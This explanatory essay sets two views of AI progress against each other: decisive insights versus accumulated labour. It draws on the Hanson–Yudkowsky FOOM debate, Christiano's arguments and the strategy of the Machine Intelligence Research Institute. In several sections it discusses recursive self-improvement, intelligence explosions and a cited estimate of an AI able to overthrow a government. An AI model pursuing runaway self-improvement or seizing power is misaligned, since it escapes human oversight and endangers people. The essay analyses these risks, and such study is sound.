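# Decisive Insights or Accumulated Labour: Two Views of What Drives Technological and AI Progress

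## What do the two views say, and where do they differ?

Writers who study technology disagree about what sets the pace of progress, and the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) has two main positions. The insight view holds that most progress comes from a few decisive ideas, often from a few people, and that such ideas are the scarce input. The production view holds that progress depends mainly on the total labour, capital and small improvements that people contribute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the internet forum LessWrong, is the best-known defender of the insight view. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have argued against him for years.

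### One invention, two readings

Supporters of both views can cite the Transformer, the neural network design behind OpenAI's GPT models and most later language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a better way to translate between languages. The best translation programs of the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot do the steps in parallel. Many of these programs also used attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh how relevant each other word is to the one it is processing. The Transformer kept attention but dropped recurrence, so a computer could process all the words of a training sentence in parallel, which modern chips do well.

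Someone who holds the insight view sees one bold change in "Attention Is All You Need" and can name the person who proposed it. A footnote in the paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention (attention among the words of a single text). Translations improved, training took less computation, and the language models of the next decade followed.

The same footnote supports the production view. It credits Niki Parmar with building, tuning and testing "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with "countless long days" on a new codebase that greatly improved the results. Much of the design came from earlier work, including attention itself and several tricks for stable training. The central formula is also an old one with a small change. The network multiplies a "query" vector for each word with a "key" vector for every word,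 and the products set how much weight each word gets. Long vectors produce large products, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected made the signal the network learns from very weak. They therefore divided the products by the square root of the vectors' length. In their base model the vectors have 64 entries, so they divided by eight.

The computation used in training has also grown. The larger of the 2017 models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, using about 2.3×10^19 arithmetic operations. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that GPT-3 (2020) used about 3×10^23 operations and that Anthropic's recent Mythos model used a little over a thousand times more. Mythos therefore used more than ten million times as many operations as the 2017 model. On this reading, the Transformer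 was a good component, and years of engineering and investment made it valuable.

Both readings fit the facts. The extra chips would have achieved less without the parallel design, and the design might have remained a result about translation if the chips had not been available. Because the effects of the idea and the spending multiplied, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. We can still ask how much more progress an extra unit of either would have brought, but that is a narrower question than the one people usually argue about.

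### The people and the forum

LessWrong is an online forum and community blog about reasoning, decision-making and AI. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in 2006 with Yudkowsky and Hanson as its main contributors. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University.

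Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in blog posts in 2008, and their collected exchange runs to more than 700 pages. In 2011 they debated it before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson reported in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. According to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, Jane Street planned a new panel on the question for October 2026.

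Christiano joined the dispute later, as an AI researcher. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the long argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, describes Christiano as having taken over the "gradualist torch" from Hanson, partly because Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano was a gradualist only in relative terms, since at that time he still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

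People often call the insight view "LessWrong-style", but the label is rough, because Christiano is also a prominent contributor to the forum and many of the objections to Yudkowsky first appeared there or in replies to his posts. One LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway in AI ability), is about whose predictions turned out better. A commenter says that the surprise, given Yudkowsky's models, was how much computing power mattered.

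### Each view at its strongest

A careful defender of the insight view accepts that engineering is necessary, but claims that even a huge effort on the wrong design achieves very little, while the right design soon attracts all the engineers and money it needs. Yudkowsky's examples, as Astral Codex Ten reports them, include the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that flew rather than giving the last failed one four times the wingspan. He expects transformative AI to arrive in the same way, after someone discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, and not as GPT-3 with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

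Careful defenders of the production view also accept that some ideas are better than others. In his summary of the 2011 debate, Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps, and that broad, powerful innovations are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones before they are useful. He adds that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. On this account, a famous idea often dates from the time when surrounding work had made it useful. Christiano, who contrasts "innovation" with "industry", expects that whenever people can build something impressive, they could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier.

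Hanson wrote that the key issue is how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He would find Yudkowsky's picture plausible if a few very large ones remained.

### What goes into AI research

Compute means the computation used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. In an early example, the smaller of the Transformer paper's two models beat the best previous English-to-German translation system, an ensemble of several networks, with less than a twentieth of the training compute.

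At an AI laboratory, engineers write the code for experiments, get training to run across many chips, monitor the runs and fix what breaks. Researchers choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results. Many people do both, as the footnote to the Transformer paper shows.

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It doesn't fit neatly into either view, because it is a matter of judgement but is exercised through hundreds of small decisions rather than one great discovery. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, another LessWrong post, treats it as a multiplier on compute, because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same compute.

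### Four claims that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating each view as a package. There are at least four separate disagreements inside it.

| Claim at issue | Usual answer on the insight view | Usual answer on the production view |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Concentration: how much of the value lies in a few ideas? | Most of it | A smaller part than the many minor improvements together |
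| (b) Dependence on people: would the ideas have come much later without their discoverers? | Often | Seldom |
| (c) Scarcity: more of which input would speed progress most? | Good ideas | Engineering labour, capital or compute |
| (d) Lasting lead: does the first discoverer stay ahead? | Quite possibly, and by a long way | Rarely, because rivals copy and catch up |

The insight view requires the value of ideas to have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few ideas account for much of the total. This is hard to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as one idea. The Transformer is a single entry on most lists of breakthroughs, but counting its division of attention scores by eight, its borrowed training tricks and its new codebase separately would give a flatter distribution for the same history.

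Even if a few discoveries account for most of the value, the particular people who made them may not matter much. A counterfactual discovery is one that would have come much later without the person who made it, and the Transformer may not qualify. Vaswani and colleagues name three other recent designs, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, that were also built to reduce step-by-step computation. Other researchers had already used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarisation. With so many people working on similar problems, someone else might well have dropped recurrence within a few years. This is a guess, but someone who accepts it can still think the Transformer was worth more than a thousand smaller improvements.

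Scarcity concerns how much one more good idea, engineer or chip would add now, whatever each contributed in the past. Reasoning models show how far this can differ from concentration. These language models, which learn by trial and reward to write out intermediate steps before they answer, were among the largest advances of recent years. Greenblatt thinks researchers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics from GPT-3 with the same approach. In his view, the idea was easy to state, but the details of implementation and tuning held people up. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, was not fully convinced, and pointed out that many researchers were already trying to solve reasoning in 2022. Greenblatt replied that they would have moved faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs, and that plentiful compute helps because it compensates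 for flawed implementations. If he is right, a very valuable idea can be available for years while engineering and compute are in short supply.

The last disagreement, over a lasting lead, was the formal subject of the 2011 debate. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion (rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. The Transformer suggests that a great idea need not bring a lasting lead, since Google's researchers published it and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. Hanson wrote that to gain such a lead, a team would need an insight so powerful that its AI found further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even though those teams share their results.

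A reader who commented on Hanson's post suggested that a lead could arise without any large insight. If the best human researcher has H insights a week, and the first AI researcher to surpass that person has 10H or 100H, small insights could still add up to a large advantage. Christiano's recent position shows that a critic of the insight view can still believe in leads that are worth stealing, while doubting that they would last. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that on the current trajectory there is a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, since China could otherwise steal the results midway.

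### Why forecasts depend on the answer

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI, and how much this speeds up progress depends heavily on which input is scarce. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, concluded from public evidence that all the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He said that whether models would also have creative ideas for new lines of research depended on further scaling. If engineering is the bottleneck, the automation Clark describes should already bring a large acceleration, but if ideas are the bottleneck, most of the acceleration won't come until models can supply them.

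Compute could limit progress under both views. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, providing 900 times the mental labour. The researchers expected that the computing time needed for experiments would still hold back progress, though they thought AI could probably draw much more insight from each experiment.

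The insight view does not always imply a sudden takeoff, or the production view a slow one. Greenblatt calls machine learning "a very shallow domain relative to math" and thinks AIs lack practical taste more than deep insight, which puts him close to the production view on what research consists of. Yet he expects four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year once AIs match the top human experts at AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that within three months he had moved from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030.

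Others are more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that the gap between their estimates is not huge, and that society needs a plan at either probability.

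## Why did Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong expect a few insights to be decisive?

Yudkowsky argued that some ideas make a great many later problems easy, and that intelligence probably rests on ideas of this kind. A machine that could find them for itself might improve very quickly. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across roughly as many fields as people can. He developed the argument in blog posts in the autumn of 2008, several of them during the debate with Hanson, and restated it with some mathematics in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

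### What counts as an insight

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example is Newton's calculus. Someone who knows calculus can use the same method to work out the motion of a falling stone, a pendulum and a planet.

He contrasts this with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic piece by piece. They first gain the ability to add five to a number, and later to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything the creatures meet, and general addition would bring no further advantage. A mind that understands addition needs none of these special cases. Evolution mostly works piecemeal, but Yudkowsky credits it with a few things that resemble insights. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make far more kinds of protein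 than cells were using when it evolved, so it made a huge number of later adaptations easier.

Yudkowsky distinguishes insights from what he calls cascades, in which one development makes a different one more likely. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. It also produced the surpluses that fed cities, where some people could spend their lives on a single subject. He suspects that this specialisation did more for the growth of knowledge than the larger population did. His theory therefore allows history to speed up abruptly without any single great idea. Insights also set off cascades, because people look for uses of a good idea and for related ideas, but repeating what Newton did would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

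From this Yudkowsky concluded that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those without them. That conclusion depends on intelligence being like mechanics, where a compact theory covers most cases, rather than like the creatures' arithmetic, where competence is a long list of special abilities. The calculus example doesn't show that it is. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had any evidence that insight applies to building minds. In 2008 he had no compact theory of intelligence to show, so he was reasoning from how other sciences had developed.

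### When the improved system does the improving

Although an insight occurs only once, it might lead to further improvements if the system it improves is also the one looking for them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers in place, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, during which the number grew by a factor of about 16,000. If k had been 0.9994, the number of neutrons would have levelled off.

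For an AI, k would measure how many further improvements each improvement allows it to find. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes three cases:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. This would happen if each equal gain in ability cost exponentially more work. An amount of work w would then yield a gain of log(w), and reinvesting that gain would yield log(w + log(w)), which is barely more.
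- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- If k is well above 1 and each round is short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

The length of each round matters as much as k. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from decaying fragments, and the growth depended on these late neutrons. With a k of 1.0006 from immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that rewrites its own code would also have short rounds, since it would not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

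He also considered self-improving programs that had not improved without limit. An optimising compiler, for example, translates a program into machine code and makes it faster, and a programmer can run one on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more improvements. The second round then adds a fifth of 20%, or 4 percentage points, and the third adds 0.8. The total gain can never pass 25%, because 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 0.25.

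EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, was a more serious test. It could rewrite its rules of thumb, including the rules for making new rules. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But it stopped improving, even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. On his account, a system needs insight as well as access to its own workings to keep improving itself.

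Hanson had offered Douglas Engelbart's team as a human example of tools that improve tools. In the 1960s the team invented the computer mouse and early hypertext, partly to speed up its own work, yet it never came close to dominating anything. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate, Hanson treats this as an example of his point about small supporting innovations. Yudkowsky answered that a mouse gives its user perhaps a 10% advantage but does not change the user's brain.

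One reader of the reactor story objected that Fermi could name the critical layer because he had a precise model of neutrons, while Yudkowsky had no comparable model of AI. By 2013 Yudkowsky largely agreed, writing that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough for calculations like Fermi's. He hoped only to learn which of the three cases was most likely. The reactor shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is such a process. Yudkowsky turned to evolution for evidence that it is.

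### The chimpanzee argument

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and had a common ancestor a few million years ago. Human brains have much the same layout as chimpanzee brains and are about four times as large, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that the step from ape to human intelligence did not take exponentially more brain tissue or an entirely new design. He argues that if blind selection could make this step with such limited changes, engineers who understand what they are doing should find it easier still.

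He supports this with an argument about energy. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour keeping the saving, and brains would shrink. Brains grew during human evolution, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the same effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting because each unit of light costs less.

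A sceptic could reply that selection for better brains may have been much stronger in the recent past, which would hide the fact that each improvement was harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time about 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought far smaller benefits than earlier ones, most of them would have disappeared before they could spread. Yudkowsky allows, however, that small gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in offspring if people strongly preferred slightly cleverer mates.

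Yudkowsky's report also gives the best objection to his reading. Much of the difference between the species may come from language, which let humans pass on what they learned. Millions of people could then build up science over thousands of years, which no single brain could have done. In that case the Moon landing reflects the accumulated work of a large population, which is close to the production view. Language would also have been a one-time gain that a smarter AI could not repeat. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed the language threshold. People have to teach each other slowly, by talking, while AIs could copy whole skills from one to another. He adds that the printing press brought enormous gains long after speech and writing. He concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

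The chimpanzee argument is good evidence that ability can rise abruptly, but weaker evidence that a few ideas are responsible. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "a whole bag of design improvements" separates the species, and that one led to the next. Since evolution produced them all without understanding, someone who holds the production view could accept every figure above and conclude that many small, blind steps are enough. The comparison also takes the chimpanzee as its starting point. A forum member, discussing a similar argument by the physicist David Deutsch, said that the last step from chimpanzee to human might need little insight, but that nobody knew how to build a chimpanzee.

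### Does research gain from more researchers?

Yudkowsky also argues that an extra decade helps a field far more than extra staff. His evidence is his impression that science and technology changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists had grown vastly. He admits that he has only a distant grasp of most of the fields he is judging.

One explanation Yudkowsky considers is that problems get harder about as fast as fields add people. Another is that discoveries have to come in order, since nobody could have invented the transistor before others had discovered electricity. He calls this "serial causal depth" and thinks it explains why Intel did not double its research staff to get new chips twice as fast. He also considers a social explanation, which he calls the hero theory: an organisation may have room for one to five people who are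 allowed to be important, and everyone else stops trying to be. That would explain why a ten-person startup often seems as innovative as a company of ten thousand, though he finds the mechanism less than convincing.

The explanations have very different implications for AI. If problems get harder or must be solved in sequence, a thousand copies of an AI researcher would face the same limits, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. If the cause is human institutions and slow communication, a single AI running on more hardware could avoid much of the problem. He leans towards the second explanation, so his low opinion of large research communities is one reason he expects so much from AI.

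Yudkowsky illustrates this with a chess match in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat The World, a large team of players who discussed their moves in an online forum. In his terms, 10^14 closely connected synapses defeated 10^18 that could communicate only through speech and argument. He later added a correction that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, and said this substantially weakened the evidence. Chess is also an odd model for research, because the team had to agree on one move at a time, whereas scientists can follow many leads at once.

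Diminishing returns from adding researchers would not show that a few insights drive most progress. Small improvements could still account for most of it, even if each new researcher adds fewer of them than the last. Economists include this effect in growth models as a parameter for the losses from researchers working in parallel.

Yudkowsky put the claim more mildly in a 2021 online discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. He agreed that new technology often takes a lot of work, sometimes from 20 or even 200 people, but said that "core researchers often don't scale well past 50". He offered no data for the figure. This claim is easier to defend than the 2013 one because it covers only core researchers. A laboratory could employ thousands of engineers while fifty people settled its direction. Yudkowsky argued that, beyond the premise that technology takes work, Christiano had to show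 that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, that several groups would invest $10 billion first, and that the first $10 billion would already bring large benefits.

### Secrets

A small team's decisive idea has to be something important that the rest of the world has missed. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI called this a "secret", a term he took from the investor Peter Thiel. He defined a secret as important information that people have not discovered, or that few know, and that gives its holder an edge. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say the Wright brothers knew one.

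Christiano explained the aeroplane differently. He allowed that the Wright brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but thought it usually takes a great deal of knowledge to make something valuable. He also believed that larger rewards attract more people. Bensinger summed up what he took to be Christiano's position with an image of buried treasure that everyone knew how to find but also knew would not make them rich. On this view, the Wright brothers could be first because early aeroplanes were worth little and few people were trying to build them. Christiano's reasoning implies that secrets become rare as a field grows, and in 2021 he already counted machine learning among the big industries.

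Bensinger objected that the size of an industry doesn't determine how much work a breakthrough takes, and that even an efficient market can miss a fact nobody has found. The atomic bomb needed rare materials and an enormous project because of physics. If the physics had been different, a single physicist might have built one in private, much as Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for seven years.

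Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted this but asked how often it happens. If, hypothetically, one technology in twenty had had a sudden, very large effect, he would start with a 5% chance for any new technology and raise it only for a specific reason. For the bomb, entirely new physics was such a reason. He saw none for AI, unless general intelligence differed in kind from what neural networks were already doing. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AGI is existing AI made larger. If it is, thousands of people are already looking in the right place, and they are unlikely to have all missed a decisive insight.

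### A theorem or a trip to Mars

Forum members had argued about this for years. In 2010 one commenter, who accepted most of what Yudkowsky said about the dangers of AI, wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues seemed to regard AGI as something like an unsolved mathematics problem. On that view, a small group with the missing insight might suddenly build AGI in a basement. The commenter thought it looked more like a huge engineering task, comparable to colonising Mars.

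Another member replied that colonising Mars is a concrete problem because engineers can list the parts, such as rockets, fuel and life support, and work on each separately, whereas nobody could write such a list for AGI. In response, the first commenter suggested that AGI might consist of thousands or even millions of narrow programs, each able to do one thing, just as the brain contains many specialised modules. Yudkowsky replied that millions were implausible because the human genome is too small to specify so many. He also asked what would happen, other than a miracle, once someone had a thousand such programs. The commenter answered that a machine with enough separate abilities would affect the world as much as a person does.

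Neither of them anticipated language models, which do not consist of thousands of hand-built modules and did not come from a private proof. The exchange still shows how the two views led to different forecasts. The commenter thought AGI might be a century or two away, because large engineering tasks take a long time. People who expected an insight gave more weight to the next few decades, because an insight could come at any moment.

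### MIRI's bet on a small group

If a few insights matter most and extra people add little, it makes sense to gather a handful of exceptional researchers and leave them alone. Yudkowsky recommended something close to this in his 2011 debate with Hanson. Chris Hallquist, a forum member and MIRI donor, quotes the passage in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013). Yudkowsky said the job was to find bright enough researchers and bring them together, without demanding results within two years to satisfy whoever had approved the grant. He was not very afraid of a government project, because he did not think masses of people or computers would solve the problem.

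Yudkowsky had already explained why he thought so few people were suitable. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he recalled a lunch with the head of a corporate AGI project, a creationist who had better credentials and far more computing power than he did. Yudkowsky thought nobody who rejects evolution could understand minds well enough to build one. He rated the people at AGI conferences as above-average scientists, but well below leading figures in mainstream AI such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. He suggested that the ablest researchers had seen how hard AGI was and had moved to problems they could solve. He based these ratings largely on conversations and personal websites, and several readers doubted that anyone could judge ability that way.

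The economist James Miller replied in the comments that people have gained more from gradual improvements than from breakthroughs. For that kind of work, he wrote, fifty people who could just barely earn a master's degree in chemistry would be worth far more than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. He expected AGI to grow out of small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search. Another reader thought the mix of people mattered, and that four geniuses with 200 competent assistants would do better than six geniuses.

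Yudkowsky also conceded in his post that the "mob" of ordinary researchers, learning from each other's partial successes and accumulating hacks, might produce an AGI without deep insight. They would do it as natural selection produced humans, with about as much control over the result. But he thought deep insight was necessary for what MIRI called Friendly AI, a system whose designers choose its goals and can rely on those goals not to change as it improves itself.

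Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2013, described its strategy in the comments on Hallquist's post. He doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself, although it might have to try if AGI came surprisingly soon and no larger organisation took on the task. MIRI had turned to technical research partly because hard problems attract extremely able young people, such as Christiano, who first became interested through a puzzle about using cryptography to contain an AI. Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI and its allies could recruit a surprisingly large share of the best "mathematician-philosophers", because Google, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency were not selecting for philosophical skill. He wrote that MIRI's own advantage in this research was Yudkowsky.

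### Criticism from inside the forum

Hallquist could not see why an organisation of MIRI's size should expect to beat Google or the US Department of Defense. He suspected a "Lone Genius Bias", a tendency to give individuals too much credit for scientific and technological progress. In films, one brilliant character often does all the science. Some people believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, though it took decades of further physics and a project of more than 100,000 people. Hallquist attributed the bias to our ancestors' having lived in small bands, where one person often really was responsible for a major achievement.

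His other evidence is that scientists increasingly work in groups. Committees now usually divide Nobel Prizes among several winners, and single-author papers have become rare in much of science. This shows that modern research needs teams, but we can infer little from it about how much the hundredth member of a team adds. Hallquist agreed with Yudkowsky that more time helps more than more researchers, and that doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time needed to solve a problem. He disagreed about how poorly research scales with added researchers, and thought the poor scaling was mostly due to problems getting harder. Muehlhauser remarked that the change in difficulty varies by field. He thought progress in physics had become much harder since 1940, while cheap sequencing had probably made progress in genomics easier.

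Muehlhauser also made the larger concession that AGI might not require deep philosophical insight. He suspected that the easiest way to reach it was to apply many people and large amounts of computing power, build what he called a "Kludge AI", and let it stumble into improving itself. He wrote that a large company or government might well succeed this way with the computers and researchers of about 2048. He pointed out that evolution had done the same, combining specialised modules with some general learning algorithms and a lot of computation. The chimpanzee argument can therefore be used against Yudkowsky's view, because evolution, which he cites as proof that intelligence is within reach, worked without insight.

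Muehlhauser nevertheless still agreed with Yudkowsky about what to do. He thought a Kludge AI was very unlikely to be safe, and hoped that the right ideas would let a few people build AI first, though he thought sheer effort could also succeed. Effort soon began to gain the advantage. In a late 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that the abilities of GPT-3, which came largely from scale, were "some evidence" for a view close to Christiano's.

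In its current form, the argument is that although language models have advanced through scale, they will not lead all the way to superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this case in his 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*, whose title recalls the older picture of a small team with modest hardware. Byrnes assumes that a new AI paradigm is still to come. If he is right, the billions of dollars that companies have spent on language models are weak evidence of what the decisive step will cost, because the money went into a different kind of system. This assumption also makes the argument hard to test before the new paradigm appears, although language models could refute it by becoming better than people at AI research and most other intellectual work without a new paradigm.

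## Why do critics who reason from economics expect many small contributions instead?

Hanson and Christiano argue that in most existing technologies, large gains came from many contributions by many people, so anyone who expects AI to be different needs a specific reason. Hanson set out his reasons in 2011, just after he debated Yudkowsky at Jane Street Capital.

### Hanson's doubts about large insights

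In his summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's key question was how "chunky", or large, the undiscovered insights into thinking are. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a machine that began with almost no knowledge would know more than the rest of the world within weeks. For this to happen, Hanson argued, the insights would have to be large, and each would have to require a restructured brain, since otherwise people could learn it. The first AI to use one would also have to find the next faster than all rival teams combined. Hanson did not count fast chips or editable code as such insights, because every competing team has them.

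Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from human beings, and Hanson thought other explanations fitted it just as well. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which might suggest that clever people have some general feature that others lack. Hanson replied that this could also happen because clever people tend to marry each other, because mental skills support one another, or because brains differ in some chemical resource. People also make systematic errors in reasoning, but every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use, and cheaper computing would allow more accuracy without a new design.

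Hanson credited culture with the human lead over chimpanzees. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough supporting traits, and that language, free hands and wider ranges took humans past that point. Chimpanzees could not copy them, whereas latecomers to farming and industry copied the pioneers and still gained a lot. Yudkowsky had pointed out that no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. Hanson answered that chimpanzees don't do simple jobs either, although they seem clever enough. He blamed temperament, since people have domesticated very few species and most animals refuse to take orders. He thought science became possible once enough people were in regular contact, without any change to the brain, and that people had probably tried something like it many times before on too small a scale.

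These replies weaken Yudkowsky's evidence, but they don't rule out large insights. If modest changes in ability had enormous effects once humans crossed a cultural threshold, AI could have a similar threshold ahead of it.

Hanson then gave five reasons of his own to think that powerful insights are rare. The most general is that, in innovation as a whole, small steps supply most of the value and broad advances are rare. An insight that improved thinking in general would have to be extraordinarily broad, because intelligence covers nearly every mental task. This is a good reason to start out sceptical. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also quotes Hanson's view that insights probably follow something like a power law, with many narrow ones and a few broad ones. Under some power laws, the few broad ones account for much of the total value.

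Another reason comes from human history. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but it made that capacity grow faster. Hanson saw the same pattern in farming and industry, and concluded that all three changes mainly helped innovations spread. This argument leaves room for very fast AI progress, since one AI can copy what another has learned far more quickly than one person can teach another. The gains would then go to many AIs, as Hanson expected, provided their owners let them share what they learn.

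He also cited older AI researchers, who said that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. This evidence is hearsay, and a rearrangement can be very valuable, as the Transformer was. His other two reasons, which later events have tested, were that AI systems lack knowledge more than they lack good design, and that most successes in AI come from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

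### How well his reasons have aged

The claim about knowledge came from Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program EURISKO and concluded from it that an AI learns faster the more it already knows. He then built Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, someone links an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers, and a program reasons from long chains of such links. Hanson thought Cyc was promising and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a meaningless label to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would at best still be able to count and check some simple logic.

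Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which now has about 25 million axioms, none of which the leading AI systems need. Hanson had conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. He had also predicted that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models could use ordinary writing first.

His broader claim about content has held up better. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and they carefully choose the mixture, including how much of it should be computer code. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for the section on data, more than for the section on architecture. Yudkowsky had expected the right architecture to make most human knowledge unnecessary. One system that learned the board game Go without human examples fits that expectation, but the most general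 systems so far have depended heavily on human writing.

Hanson's point about hardware has held up best. During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's with the right program. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute developers used for training runs doubled about every six months, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attributes most of the improvement in those years to that growth. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers needed so much compute because they were not clever enough to manage with less, which may be true but is very hard to test.

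Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI projects could use each other's work, which affects how long a lead can last. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw many incompatible designs and expected improvements to stay within the system that made them. Hanson expected designs to converge as people learned what worked, as car designs had. They did converge, mostly on the Transformer, and an improvement to it can now help with speech, images and text. This is evidence against lasting leads, but someone who believes in powerful insights would also expect one design to spread to nearly every task.

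In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that about ten insights were still missing, and thought that perhaps only one or two would be important. Hanson held that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. One forum member objected that the first version of a system is usually full of workarounds that developers later remove, so the lasting difference between the two models might be two ideas or fewer.

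Hanson's view of progress did not help him predict its speed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. That already looks far too long. Many small contributions can add up quickly when enough people, with enough money and chips, make them at once.

### Christiano on valuable ideas and crowded fields

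Christiano made a simpler argument in the 2021 discussion, based on his claims that useful things generally take a lot of work and that larger rewards attract more people. A small team that hopes to profit from a secret invention can't finish it alone if it needs a lot of work. If it needs little work and is worth a fortune, many others will be looking for it, and somebody has probably found at least a weaker version.

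The argument is most convincing in a crowded field. Christiano accepted that large jumps happen where few people have been trying, and he explained the sudden success of Go programs this way.

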